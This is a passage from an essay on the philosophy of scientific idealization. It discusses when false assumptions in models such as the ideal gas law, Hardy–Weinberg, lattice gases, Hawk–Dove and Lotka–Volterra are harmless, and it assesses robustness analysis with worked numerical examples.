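The pressure now rises smoothly as the volume shrinks, at every temperature, and the gas never separates into liquid and vapour. In the full equation, the highest temperature at which pressure can liquefy the gas is 8a/(27Rb), which is about 304 K for carbon dioxide and falls to zero along with a. Assuming no attraction therefore removes liquefaction, even though that assumption alone changes the pressure in the first container by less than 1 per cent. The size of the molecules also matters, because if they attracted one another but took up no space, nothing in the equation would stop the gas from collapsing to a point.

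Whether collisions matter also depends on what is being explained. Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that a gas needs at least some interaction between its particles to reach equilibrium, and that its pressure and temperature are not well defined until it does. Collisions therefore help to explain how a gas reaches a state where Boyle's law applies, even if they make no difference to the law once the gas is in that state. They also explain why gases spread slowly. At 300 K, carbon dioxide molecules move at roughly 400 metres per second, so without collisions they would cross a room in about a hundredth of a second.

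A cause is therefore a difference-maker only relative to what is being explained, which includes how precise the answer has to be. For example, we can't say whether attraction between molecules makes a difference until we specify what we want to explain and how precisely.

There is a further complication, because a model can be accurate even if it leaves out causes that do matter. For one mole, the van der Waals equation gives

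B = b − a/RT

so the size of the molecules and the attraction between them push the pressure in opposite directions. In the one-litre container at 300 K, their size raises it by about 4 per cent and their attraction lowers it by about 15 per cent. If we correct only for size, we get 26.1 bar, which is further from 22.4 than the uncorrected 24.9 was.

At about 1,030 K, the two contributions to B cancel in the equation. The ideal gas law is then within 0.2 per cent of the van der Waals pressure at one litre, although each effect alone would still change the pressure by more than 4 per cent. By Elgin and Sober's test, the two idealizations are harmless if we correct both at once, but not if we correct only one. Strevens's procedure keeps the premise that the two effects nearly balance. Someone who saw only the accurate prediction might conclude that neither effect existed. Rice (2019), in *Models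 Don't Decompose That Way*, extends this worry to every attempt to separate a model's relevant parts from its irrelevant ones.

### Are the false assumptions part of the explanation?

Philosophers who agree that idealizations are useful still disagree about whether a false assumption can be part of a good explanation. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik uses "veritism" for the view that explanations must be at least approximately true. Strevens counts as a veritist because he thinks idealizations convey truths about which causes make a difference. Kareem Khalifa requires belief in an approximately true explanation and regards idealizations as scaffolding that helps people reach it. According to Potochnik, Christopher Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists entirely of true propositions, and Insa Lawler holds that idealizations make understanding possible without being part of it.

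Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the false part of an idealization is only a convenience. It makes a calculation easier or a fact more noticeable, but a more accurate derivation would yield the same knowledge with more effort. One objection is that making a fact noticeable itself contributes to knowledge. They reply with a deliberately silly example of people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story would help these people see something true, but Sullivan and Khalifa think this is no reason to credit it with value as a source of knowledge.

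Catherine Elgin and Potochnik think the falsehoods do more than this. Potochnik's best example is the use of game theory to explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments. The model assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which is not how genes work. If a biologist replaces that assumption with the real genetics of one species, the explanation becomes more accurate but no longer represents the pattern that bacteria and governments share. Potochnik thinks the assumption is part of what the explanation represents, because depicting inheritance as simpler than it is conveys that the real system of inheritance doesn't disturb the pattern.

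She also thinks veritism makes scientific practice hard to understand. If truth is the aim, it is unclear why scientists keep idealized explanations when they have more accurate ones, or why they want several accounts of the same phenomenon. She claims only that her view explains these practices better, not that she has refuted veritism.

Doyle and colleagues, including Khalifa, defended a position closer to hers. They argued that the derivation without interactions gives an understanding of the ideal gas law at least as good as the virial derivation does. Although the virial derivation better explains why interactions don't matter, the simpler one makes it more obvious that they don't. They added that the virial derivation also idealizes, since it yields the ideal gas law exactly only in the limit of infinite volume and infinitely many particles. Khalifa later gave up one premise of this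 defence, that easier calculation and greater salience help produce knowledge.

This dispute matters less for inferences about the world than it first appears to. Both sides require some kind of accuracy, and Potochnik's claim that real inheritance does not disturb the pattern of cooperation can be tested just as one of Strevens's flags can. The infinite limit is not a serious obstacle either. The correction terms don't have to vanish if a conclusion only has to be accurate to 1 per cent, and at 22.4 litres they come to about half a per cent. To rely on an inference, we need reason to believe that its conclusion would still hold if the false assumption were corrected, whether or not that assumption counts as part of the explanation.

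An example that Doyle and colleagues use to argue for their own view supports this point. Physicists have modelled liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting particles, which is not even approximately true of a liquid. The model implies a change of state at 3.3 K, whereas real helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 K. The model may well help people understand the change, but experimenters had already observed it when physicists first compared the model with helium. Without those observations, inferring the behaviour of a strongly interacting liquid from a gas with no interactions would have been little more than a guess.

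One part of the disagreement does affect inference. Strevens thinks a modeller may distort only what makes no difference. In her earlier paper, *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik also lets modellers distort real difference-makers that are incidental to the pattern under study. A biologist interested in natural selection may assume an infinite population even though drift influenced the trait, provided that drift did not swamp selection. The assumption shows only that the biologist is not studying drift. A reader who interpreted it using Strevens's account would wrongly conclude that drift had made no difference.

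Both sides can accept another use of false assumptions. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, use a case from astrophysics to argue that an idealized model can serve as a comparison that brings out the relevant features of the real system. The carbon dioxide table can be read this way. The ideal gas gives the pressure that would exist without attraction or molecular size, and the gap between the columns measures their combined effect. That conclusion depends on the difference between the two models, so the ideal gas doesn't have to resemble carbon dioxide closely.

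### Does one have to know the answer already?

One could object that Strevens's procedure is circular because it starts from a true causal model. Scientists need the true model to tell which distortions are safe, but once they have it, they don't need an idealized one to draw conclusions. The objection looks stronger because Strevens starts from causal influences in fundamental physics, and hardly anyone outside physics knows how their explanations connect to it.

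The objection fails as a criticism of Strevens's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens is describing what must be true for an explanation to be good, not how scientists discover that it is. A claim can have a clear meaning even if it is hard to check. The objection is more serious as a criticism of the procedure's practicality, but it assumes that scientists need the whole causal story, and often they need much less.

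Experiments can reveal a difference-maker without revealing how it works. A randomized trial can show that a drug speeds recovery even when nobody knows the mechanism. Scientists likewise found the ideal gas law by measurement before anyone derived it from the behaviour of molecules.

Coarse information can also make finer information unnecessary. Woodward calls a detail conditionally irrelevant if learning it adds no information about the outcome once we know certain larger-scale quantities. For many purposes, someone who knows the temperature and volume of a gas gains almost nothing by learning the positions of its molecules.

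A rough limit on the size of an effect is often enough to justify omitting it. Suppose a chemist doesn't know what forces act between carbon dioxide molecules, but has reason to think that B lies between −0.2 and +0.2 litres per mole and that the later terms are negligible. In a 22.4-litre container, interactions then change the pressure by less than 1 per cent. The chemist can safely ignore them there without knowing whether they raise or lower the pressure.

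These answers avoid the circularity only where scientists can experiment on the target or have independent grounds for a limit. Otherwise, they may use robustness analysis, looking for a cause that produces the same result in several models with different false assumptions. Even a good experiment shows what makes a difference only under the conditions it covered. A chemist who had studied carbon dioxide only at around one bar would have excellent evidence that the attraction between its molecules was irrelevant to its pressure, but no reason to expect the gas to turn into a liquid at nearly 70 bar.

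## Models whose true and false parts cannot be separated

In the carbon dioxide example, a chemist could correct for the size of the molecules, for the attraction between them, or for both, and watch the pressure change. Most defences of idealization assume that a scientist could do something like this for any good model, at least in principle. Rice denies it. He finds three assumptions behind the defences he rejects:

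- The target divides into features that are relevant to the explanandum and features that are not.
- The model divides into accurate parts and inaccurate parts, whose contributions can be told apart.
- In a successful model, the accurate parts match the relevant features, and the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

Rice finds these assumptions in Strevens's account of difference-makers, in Elgin and Sober's test for harmless idealizations, and in the view that a model in neuroscience explains only if its components map onto those of a real mechanism. He doesn't think it helps to require only that a model capture the most important causes, because the models he discusses distort those too. He attacks the second and third assumptions. He sees no good argument for the first, but would rather not make a theory of models depend on a claim about how the world is structured.

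### Testing the counterexamples

His first example is the ideal gas law. To connect it with the behaviour of molecules, physicists use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the share of molecules moving at each speed. According to Rice, they can derive this distribution only by assuming that the molecules don't interact and that their velocities are statistically independent. Without those assumptions the mathematics doesn't apply, so nobody can remove the false part and still derive the distribution from the true part.

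This example is weaker than it looks. In classical physics, the probability of a state of a gas at equilibrium is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the total energy. That energy is the sum of a kinetic part K, which depends only on the velocities, and a potential part U, which depends only on the positions. So

e^(−E/kT) = e^(−K/kT) × e^(−U/kT)

The forces between molecules affect only the second factor, so the velocities have the same distribution in a gas with strong forces as in an ideal gas at the same temperature. Relativity and quantum mechanics do change the distribution, as Rice notes, but hardly at all for carbon dioxide at room temperature.

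Rice anticipates this answer. He accepts that removing an idealization may produce a modified model or a different explanation, and says the important question is how far the distortion spreads. That may be a good reply about explanation, but someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion is safe can use the modified model to check it.

The second example comes from population genetics, where R. A. Fisher modelled his method on the theory of gases. He treated the events in individual lives as random and independent, assumed an infinite population, and averaged. He could then describe a whole population by a mean and a variance, without knowing anything about particular organisms. His imaginary populations had no migration, genetic recombination, interaction between genes or drift.

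The Hardy–Weinberg model is a smaller relative of Fisher's and easier to test. If two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q, then after one generation of random mating the three possible genotypes have the frequencies

p², 2pq and q²

and they keep them from then on. The model assumes an infinite population with no selection, mutation or migration. Rice objects that drift makes a difference in every real population, so the model distorts a difference-maker and the third assumption fails.

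Whether he is right depends on the explanandum. In a randomly mating population of N individuals, chance typically changes p by about √(pq/2N) in one generation. Over many generations, drift also reduces the expected share of individuals that carry both variants. For two variants that start out equally common, the effects are these:

| Population size | Typical change in p in one generation | Expected loss of mixed genotypes after 100 generations |
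| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.35 percentage points | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5 percentage points | 63% |

Anyone predicting the genetic variety of 50 animals a hundred generations from now has to account for drift. But G. H. Hardy published his version of the model in 1908 to answer a different question, whether a dominant trait would spread merely because it was dominant. The model implies that it wouldn't, and this conclusion also holds in a finite population, because drift is as likely to make a variant rarer as to make it more common. The table also shows that biologists can do without the assumption of an infinite population, although the mathematics gets harder.

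Rice's best biological case, from *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, is a model of eider ducks. In winter these ducks dive for mussels, and they often dive most at the start and end of a foraging period, when strong currents make diving least profitable. Joel Heath and colleagues divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step a model duck could dive, rest on the water or rest on the ice, and the biologists calculated which sequence would gain it the most energy. A version that included the time needed for digestion matched the observed pattern better than versions based only on the time available or only on the profitability of diving.

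Like other models of its kind, this one assumes that natural selection favours whichever strategy gains the most energy. It also assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and constant selection pressures. Rice points out that these assumptions misrepresent selection itself, the cause that is supposed to explain the behaviour.

Even so, the model's true and false parts can be separated fairly well for some purposes. The biologists estimated the energy used in diving and the speeds of the currents from observations, and they tested the importance of digestion by comparing versions of the model with and without it. That comparison supports the conclusion that digestion affects the ducks' timetable. It provides almost no evidence about how the ducks came to behave this way, and Rice's criticism applies fully to that question.

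He himself thinks that many idealized models are holistic distortions, which misrepresent their targets throughout, including the difference-makers, and cannot be sorted into true and false parts. Scientists accept the distortion because it lets them use mathematics that would not otherwise apply. They can then find out how one feature of the target depends on another, even if the dependence holds in the model for quite different reasons than in the target. The examples above don't show that most models are like this, but some models misdescribe nearly everything in their targets.

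### Why a crude model can behave like a real fluid

One such model is the lattice gas, the main example in *Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice 2014). It consists of point particles on a hexagonal grid. At each step, every particle moves to the next node in one of six directions. When particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid is made of points that jump between the nodes of a grid. Yet averaged over many particles, the lattice gas flows through a pipe with the same parabolic velocity profile as smoothly flowing water, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

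Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains this flow because we can show why the details that distinguish water from the lattice gas are irrelevant, not because the model has features in common with water. Water and the lattice gas belong to the same universality class, a set of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite differences in their small-scale details.

Physicists took the term from the study of critical points. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives a striking example. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to nothing, in proportion to

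|(T − T_c)/T_c|^β

with β about 0.33. The critical temperature is 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon, but β is the same. It is also the same for the magnetization of certain magnets as they lose their magnetism, and for the ordering of atoms in certain alloys. In each case, coming ten times closer to the critical temperature reduces the quantity by a factor of about 2.1.

A technique called renormalization explains the agreement. The physicist replaces each small block of a model with an average, rescales the result to compare it with the original, and repeats this many times. Each round removes some small-scale detail. Models that began very differently end up at the same description, which physicists call a fixed point, and the fixed point determines β. If the forces are short-range, the fixed point a model reaches depends essentially on the number of dimensions of space and on how many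 numbers it takes to describe the order that appears at the transition. The fluids, magnets and alloys above all have three dimensions and need one number to describe their order.

A physicist can therefore calculate β for xenon from the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down. Physicists invented the model in the 1920s to explain magnetism, but it failed as an account of what happens inside a magnet. It still gives a good estimate of β because it meets the two conditions.

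### The sex ratio as a worked case

Batterman and Rice also apply the idea to Fisher's explanation of the equal sex ratio, which takes only simple arithmetic to follow.

Suppose a generation has 200 males and 800 females, who together have 1,600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 8 offspring each and females average 2. A parent with 2 sons and 8 daughters can expect 2 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 32 grandchildren, while a parent with 10 sons can expect 80. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it spreads. Males then become more common and average fewer offspring each, until the advantage of having sons disappears when the sexes are equally numerous.

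More generally, let M and F be the numbers of males and females, and let c_m and c_f be what it costs a parent to raise a son or a daughter. Selection stops favouring either sex when

M × c_m = F × c_f

If a son costs twice as much as a daughter, the population settles at one male for every two females.

The argument doesn't depend on the species, the number of genes or how animals choose mates. It still holds if only 10 of the 200 males father all the offspring, because the 200 males still average 8 offspring each. A model with an infinite population and crude genetics can therefore give the right sex ratio for both seals and songbirds.

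However, the argument assumes that sons compete for mates with males from the whole population. Some parasitic wasps lay their eggs in isolated hosts, and the young mate with one another before the females leave. If a mother has many sons there, they compete mostly with their own brothers. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that if n mothers share a host, selection favours a proportion of sons equal to (n − 1)/2n. This is 25 per cent for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten, and it approaches one half only as n becomes large. These wasps are therefore outside the class of populations that the argument covers, even though they have two sexes and evolve by natural selection, as seals do.

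### Lange's reply

In 2015 Marc Lange made three objections to Batterman and Rice, which *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets out and responds to. First, he argued that if the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, which no scientist would accept. Second, he argued that reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature the systems have in common, so the account becomes the kind it was meant to replace. Third, he saw no reason why an explanation that appeals to a shared symmetry must also explain why the symmetry exists.

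The reply to Lange is that he has mistaken what Batterman and Rice are trying to explain. They want to explain why many different systems show the same pattern, whereas his objections concern the behaviour of one system. Without renormalization, nobody could tell whether the lattice gas resembles water by coincidence, or how far to trust the resemblance.

Each side seems to be right about a different question, and Rodriguez separates the two questions for critical points. The features that place xenon in its class explain why it has a β of 0.33, but explaining why there is such a class at all requires renormalization.

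Lange's emphasis on shared features is more useful for drawing conclusions about a new target. According to the defence of Batterman and Rice, the lattice gas and real fluids are alike in that their parts interact only locally, they conserve certain quantities, and they have certain symmetries. In the 1970s physicists tried a square grid with rules that also conserved particles and momentum, but even on a large scale the flow depended on its direction relative to the grid, which is not true of water. The hexagonal grid has enough symmetry to avoid this. A crude model therefore needs enough symmetry, as well as the right conserved quantities, to stand in for a real fluid.

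Universality also risks making the inference circular. Rice describes the class as the set of systems that display the patterns of dependence the modeller is interested in. On that definition, saying that a target belongs to the class already implies that the model's conclusion holds for it. We learn something new only if we can identify members in some other way, as physicists can by counting dimensions and biologists can by finding out where sons look for mates. Rice thinks scientists may rely on a universality class before anyone has explained it. Doing so is ordinary induction when the target is much like systems already observed, but close to guessing when it is very different.

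### Models that show only what is possible

Some modellers don't even claim that their model behaves like a particular real system. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) discusses the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s. Animals of the same species often hold back in fights. This puzzled biologists, who expected natural selection to favour individuals that fought as hard as they could. Many concluded that restraint must have evolved because it benefited the group.

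In the game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury costs C. A Dove makes threatening displays but retreats if attacked. If V is 4 and C is 10, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Among Doves a Hawk does better than its neighbours, and among Hawks a Dove does. If p is the proportion of Hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

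−3p + 4(1 − p) = 2(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.4, or V/C in general. Only 16 per cent of encounters are then between two Hawks. The average payoff is 1.2, although a population of Doves would average 2, so the restraint in this model can't be there because it is best for the group.

Rohwer and Rice count seven idealizations in the Hawk-Dove model, including an infinite population, asexual reproduction, random pairing and payoffs that never change. They argue that the model fits none of Weisberg's three kinds of idealization, because nobody needs to correct it later, it doesn't isolate the main causes in any real population, and one such model is enough for its purpose. They call the practice hypothetical pattern idealization. The model shows how restraint could evolve, but doesn't explain how it evolved in a particular animal, such as deer.

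A conclusion about what is possible needs much less support from the target. Biologists had argued in general terms that selection among individuals would favour all-out fighting, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute that argument. The game gives no reason to expect 40 per cent Hawks anywhere. It also doesn't show that restraint could evolve in every species, since there might be a special reason to think that, for example, sexual reproduction would prevent it.

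### When the division into parts is the idealization

Rice did not challenge the assumption that the target divides into separable features. Scientists make a stronger version of this assumption whenever they study a complex system by dividing it into components. In a passage Rice quotes, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson warn that this approach imposes the assumption that each component operates mainly by its own internal principles. Byrnes makes this kind of assumption by dividing the brain into two subsystems. If the assumption is badly wrong, everything the model implies about either part may be wrong too.

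The parts of a system rarely operate in complete isolation, but they may be nearly isolated. In 1962 the social scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger or faster than those between them. Each part then behaves almost as though the others weren't there over a short time, and over a long time the others affect it only through overall quantities, such as an average.

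Simon's illustration was a building that loses no heat to the outside. Its rooms have thick walls between them, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. In room A the cubicles start at 30 °C and 20 °C, and in room B at 12 °C and 8 °C, so the rooms average 25 °C and 10 °C. For every degree of difference between the two cubicles in a room, each changes by 1 degree per hour towards the other. Each cubicle also exchanges heat with one cubicle in the other room, at the lower rate of ε degrees per hour for every degree of difference. After t hours the average temperature of room A is

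17.5 + 7.5e^(−2εt)

A model that treats the rooms as separate leaves this average at 25 °C for ever. The table compares it with the full calculation.

| Exchange between rooms (ε) | Room A after 3 hours | Room A after 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (separate rooms) | 25.0 °C | 25.0 °C |
| 0.001 | 25.0 °C | 23.6 °C |
| 0.01 | 24.6 °C | 18.5 °C |
| 0.1 | 21.6 °C | 17.5 °C |
| 1 | 17.5 °C | 17.5 °C |

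When ε is 0.01, treating the rooms as separate gives an error of less than half a degree after three hours. By then the cubicles within room A differ by only about 0.02 degrees, so a single temperature describes the room well. After 100 hours the error is 6.5 degrees, and one can still ignore differences between cubicles but not heat flow between the rooms. When ε is 1, the walls between rooms conduct as well as the partitions, so treating the rooms as separate is not a good approximation at any time.

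An engineer can also go wrong by dividing a nearly decomposable building into the wrong parts. Suppose the building is the same and ε is still 0.01, but the engineer groups each cubicle in room A with its partner across the thick wall. The two groups start with average temperatures of 21 °C and 14 °C. A model that treats them as separate predicts that these averages will stay the same, but the gap between them falls from 7 degrees to less than 1 within an hour.

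Connections can also produce behaviour that neither part has alone. In a simple model of an arms race, x and y are the amounts by which two countries' military spending exceeds its normal level:

dx/dt = −x + cy

dy/dt = −y + cx

Each country's spending would return to normal if the other did nothing, but each also reacts to the other's spending with strength c. If both start at the same level, they return to normal 10 per cent more slowly than either would alone when c is 0.1, and take ten times as long when c is 0.9. If c is above 1, spending grows without limit. An analyst who studied each country separately would conclude that both were stable, which is true of the pair only if c is below 1.

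Showing that a division is harmless therefore requires evidence about the connections as well as the parts. The most direct evidence comes from holding one part in each of several states and checking whether the other part changes in a way that matters to the conclusion. The experiment has to be done in both directions and run for as long as the conclusion is meant to hold, since three hours of measurements in the building would have shown little sign of the error at 100 hours. It also has to measure a connection's effect, not just how much energy or information passes through it. For example, a thermostat sends a boiler little more than on and off signals, but it largely determines how warm the house is.

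If nobody can do that experiment, a modeller can put the connection back into the model and raise its strength to the highest plausible value. An analyst who knew only that c was below 0.5 could safely conclude that the two countries' spending would return to normal, taking at most twice as long as either country's would alone. If the plausible range ran from 0.5 to 1.5, the analyst could not tell from studying the countries separately even whether their spending would rise or fall.

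## Robustness analysis: conclusions shared by several false models

Robustness analysis checks whether several models with different false assumptions yield the same result. A modeller can usually replace one false assumption with another and see whether the conclusion changes, even when nobody knows what a true assumption would be. The ecologist Richard Levins described the method in 1966, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. As Weisberg (2005) explains in *Robustness Analysis*, physicists can often use a well-tested theory to work out how much error a simplification causes, but population biologists have no such theory. Levins's best-known phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", sums up his advice that they treat the same problem with several models and look for results that all of them share.

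The philosopher William Wimsatt applied the idea more widely, to agreement between different senses, instruments and experiments. We have more reason to believe in a table we can both see and touch than in one we can only see. But agreement among models is harder to interpret than agreement among instruments, because two thermometers in a room are both affected by the air, while a model's implications depend only on what its makers put into it.

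### The Volterra principle

The standard example began with fish. During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and fishery statistics showed that the proportion of predatory fish went up. It went down again when fishing returned to its old level. Vito Volterra explained the change with a model that Alfred Lotka had developed independently. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

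dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply without predators, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. Their averages over a cycle equal the numbers at which neither would change, which we can call the balance point:

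V = m/(ab) and P = r/a

The average number of prey therefore depends on how fast the predators die, not on how fast the prey breed. If predators die faster, each survivor has to catch more prey to keep the predator population steady, which it can do only when prey are more plentiful.

If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, both averages are 10. A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The averages become 14 prey and 8 predators, so a poison that is equally deadly to both species leaves more prey than before. Biologists call this the Volterra principle. It explains the fishery statistics, because fishing acts like the poison. It also implies that farmers who spray an insect pest can end up with more of it if the spray also kills the insects that eat it.

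The model is plainly false in some respects. It lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, and it lets a predator eat any amount. Weisberg discusses versions that correct these assumptions. To limit the prey, we replace rV with rV(1 − V/K), where K is the largest number of prey the environment can support. To limit the predators' appetite, we replace aV, the number of prey each predator catches, with c(1 − e^(−aV/c)), which never exceeds c. With K = 50, c = 4 and the other numbers as before, the balance points are these:

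| Model | Prey without poison | Prey with poison | Predators without poison | Predators with poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volterra's original | 10 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Limited prey growth | 10 | 14 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Limited prey growth and appetite | 11.5 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Limited prey growth, no predators | 50 | 40 | – | – |

The poison increases the number of prey in every model with predators and reduces it in the one without. This is good evidence that predation causes the increase.

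Other features of Volterra's model disappear when we change it in these ways. In the original, the cycles continue forever and their size depends only on the starting numbers. If we add only a limit on prey growth, however weak, the cycles die away. If we also limit the predators' appetite, cycles can persist, but their eventual size no longer depends on the starting numbers. A biologist with only the original model could not have known that these features were less trustworthy than the predicted effect of the poison.

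### From several models to a robust theorem

Weisberg divides the method into four steps:

1. Examine a varied set of models for a result they have in common.
2. Find the structure that the models share and that produces this result.
3. Interpret the shared structure and the result as claims about real things, such as animals, rather than about equations.
4. Vary the models further to find out what would break the connection between the structure and the result.

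He calls the product a robust theorem, which has the form "Other things being equal, if this causal structure is present, then this result will occur." In his version of the Volterra principle, the structure is that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. The result is that a poison that kills both will increase the number of prey and reduce the number of predators.

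Because the theorem is conditional, we can use it to predict what will happen in a particular lake only if we also know that the lake has the right structure and that nothing else there interferes with the effect.

An inference from a model is justified when its conclusion would still follow if the truth, F*, replaced the model's false assumptions. In robustness analysis, a modeller shows that the conclusion follows from the true assumptions combined with each of several sets of false ones. The modeller then infers by induction from this sample that the conclusion also follows when the true assumptions are combined with F*. Most of the debate about the method is about whether the sample is good enough to support that induction.

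### How far the principle extends

Weisberg and Reisman (2008) tested the Volterra principle more widely in *The Robust Volterra Principle* and found that it has three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the numbers in a model, such as the attack rate. It has structural robustness if it survives the addition or removal of a cause, such as a limit on prey growth. It has representational robustness if it survives a change to a different type of model. To test this last kind, they used a simulation that tracked individual animals, divided time and space into steps, and included chance, whereas the equations above allow fractions of an animal.

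A predator and its prey are negatively coupled if more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. According to Weisberg and Reisman, a general poison will in that case increase the number of prey and reduce the number of predators, other things being equal.

*The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) replaces the list of differential-equation models with a single proof. Let g be the growth rate per head of prey and p the number of prey each predator catches. At the balance point, prey are born exactly as fast as predators catch them, so Vg = Pp and

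P/V = g/p

When a poison raises the predators' death rate, p has to rise for the surviving predators to maintain their numbers, which requires more prey. The extra crowding lowers the prey's growth rate g, or at least doesn't raise it, and the poison lowers it further. So P/V must fall. The proof assumes that crowding never speeds up prey growth, that predators catch more when there are more prey, and that there is a balance point both with and without the poison. It covers infinitely many models that meet these conditions, so the result doesn't depend on whether the examples were representative.

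But the proof covers only the ratio of predators to prey. Weisberg and Reisman's version also implies that the number of predators falls, as it did in every model in the table. If we change K to 500 and c to 1.5 in the third model, however, the same poison raises the prey at the balance point from 16.5 to 40.6 and the predators from 15.9 to 20.9. Ecologists call an increase caused by extra deaths a hydra effect. The populations in this case cycle around the balance point, and their averages may differ from it, so we would need a simulation to tell whether the average number of predators also rises. Still, changing two numbers reversed a result about the balance point that three models had shared, so the weaker claim about the ratio is much safer.

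### Is agreement evidence?

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised what is still the main objection to the method. If scientists know that one of the models is true, whatever follows from all the models must be true. If they don't know this, the models may all agree on something false. For example, one person who thinks whales are sharks and another who thinks they are salmon will both conclude that whales have gills. Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was proposing to confirm claims about nature without observing it, which they thought could not work.

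Robustness analysis can be useful even when one of the models is true, because scientists may know that the set contains a true model without knowing which one it is. Harris (2025) gives a parallel example in *Robustness Reexamined*. An investigator knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder. Suppose there are ten people in the room and five equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and everyone else guesses at random. Agreement is good evidence here even though nine of the ten people are guessing. The first suspect's chance of being guilty starts at 20 per cent and rises to 28 per cent if the first person questioned names that suspect, 60 per cent if the first five do, 92 per cent if the first nine do, and 100 per cent if all ten do.

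Modellers seldom know that their set includes an adequate model. They can argue instead that the more models agree, the more likely it is that at least one of them is adequate for the question and gives the shared answer. But Harris notes that this argument requires some idea of what an adequate model would look like and of how well the set covers the possibilities. An investigator who didn't know whether anyone in the room was a witness would learn much less from their agreement.

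Levins replied that Orzack and Sober had misunderstood him. On his account, scientists use observation both to choose the core of the models and to test what follows from it. Robustness analysis helps them find out "how much we can get away with not knowing". His original description, which Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) quote, also called for models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently, so an arbitrary collection of false models would not qualify.

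Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument applies to arbitrary collections of models, but thinks robust theorems are different because they make only a conditional claim. Their support comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a certain kind of mathematics can represent a certain kind of thing. Suppose a biologist has watched a population grow for twenty generations in the pattern that the logistic equation describes. Predicting that this pattern will continue is much riskier than saying that the equation will predict the population's size if it does. Similarly, ecologists' past success with differential equations gives them reason to believe that what follows from the equations will hold for animals that fit them. Robustness analysis identifies the theorem, and this earlier evidence supports it.

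This is a good answer to the charge of confirmation without observation, but it makes the method's contribution modest, because the evidence supports the link between the structure and the result, not the claim that a particular lake has the structure. Weisberg tries to fill that gap by arguing that if a sufficiently varied set of models for a phenomenon share a structure, the phenomenon very likely has it too. I don't find this convincing, since modelers can copy a structure from one another. For example, every model with predators in the table above assumes that they eat only this one kind of prey. A predator that lived mainly on something else would depend much less on these prey, and the poison might then reduce both populations.

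### Why independence matters

Agreement among models is weaker evidence for a claim if the models share a mistake. Suppose that a claim initially has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that a model has a 90 per cent chance of yielding the claim if it is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. One model that yields the claim triples the odds that the claim is true, which raises its probability to 25 per cent. Four independent models multiply the odds by 81, which raises the probability to 90 per cent. But if one shared assumption produces the result in all four, the last three add no evidence, and the probability stays at 25 per cent.

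| Relation between the four models | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 81 | 90% |
| 10% chance that a shared assumption produces the result | 18 | 67% |
| A shared assumption certainly produces the result | 3 | 25% |

Even a slight suspicion of a shared source removes most of the benefit. In the middle case, the factor would fall from 18 to about 13 if ten models agreed instead of four, because such complete agreement suggests the models have a common source.

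Harris illustrates the extreme case with a second room, where everyone has promised to give the same answer whether or not they saw the murder. After questioning one person, the investigator learns nothing from the rest. Climate scientists have tried to measure how different their models are, partly to find out how close the models come to this situation. Harris doubts that overall difference is what matters. Two models that differ only in how they represent clouds may cover more of the relevant uncertainty than two that differ in many unimportant ways.

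Jonah Schupbach (2018) proposed a test that does not require full independence. A new way of getting the result passes if it rules out a rival explanation for the earlier ones. His example is the jittering of pollen grains in water, which Robert Brown observed in 1827. One might have explained the motion by a sexual drive in the pollen, but inorganic particles jittered too. This ruled out the sexual explanation and made Einstein's later one, collisions with molecules, more likely. For a set of models, the rival explanation is that some false assumption produces the result. A modeller can rule it out by getting the same result without that assumption.

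Harris objects that the two cases are less alike than they look, because molecules make pollen grains move but the real climate doesn't make a climate model warm up. To explain why two models agree, we would have to suppose both that their result is true and that both models are good guides to it. But two models may make incompatible assumptions about clouds. If the difference matters to the result, at most one of the models can be a good guide, except by luck. If it doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, and their agreement rules nothing out. Harris adds that a scientist who doesn't know whether the difference matters is no better off.

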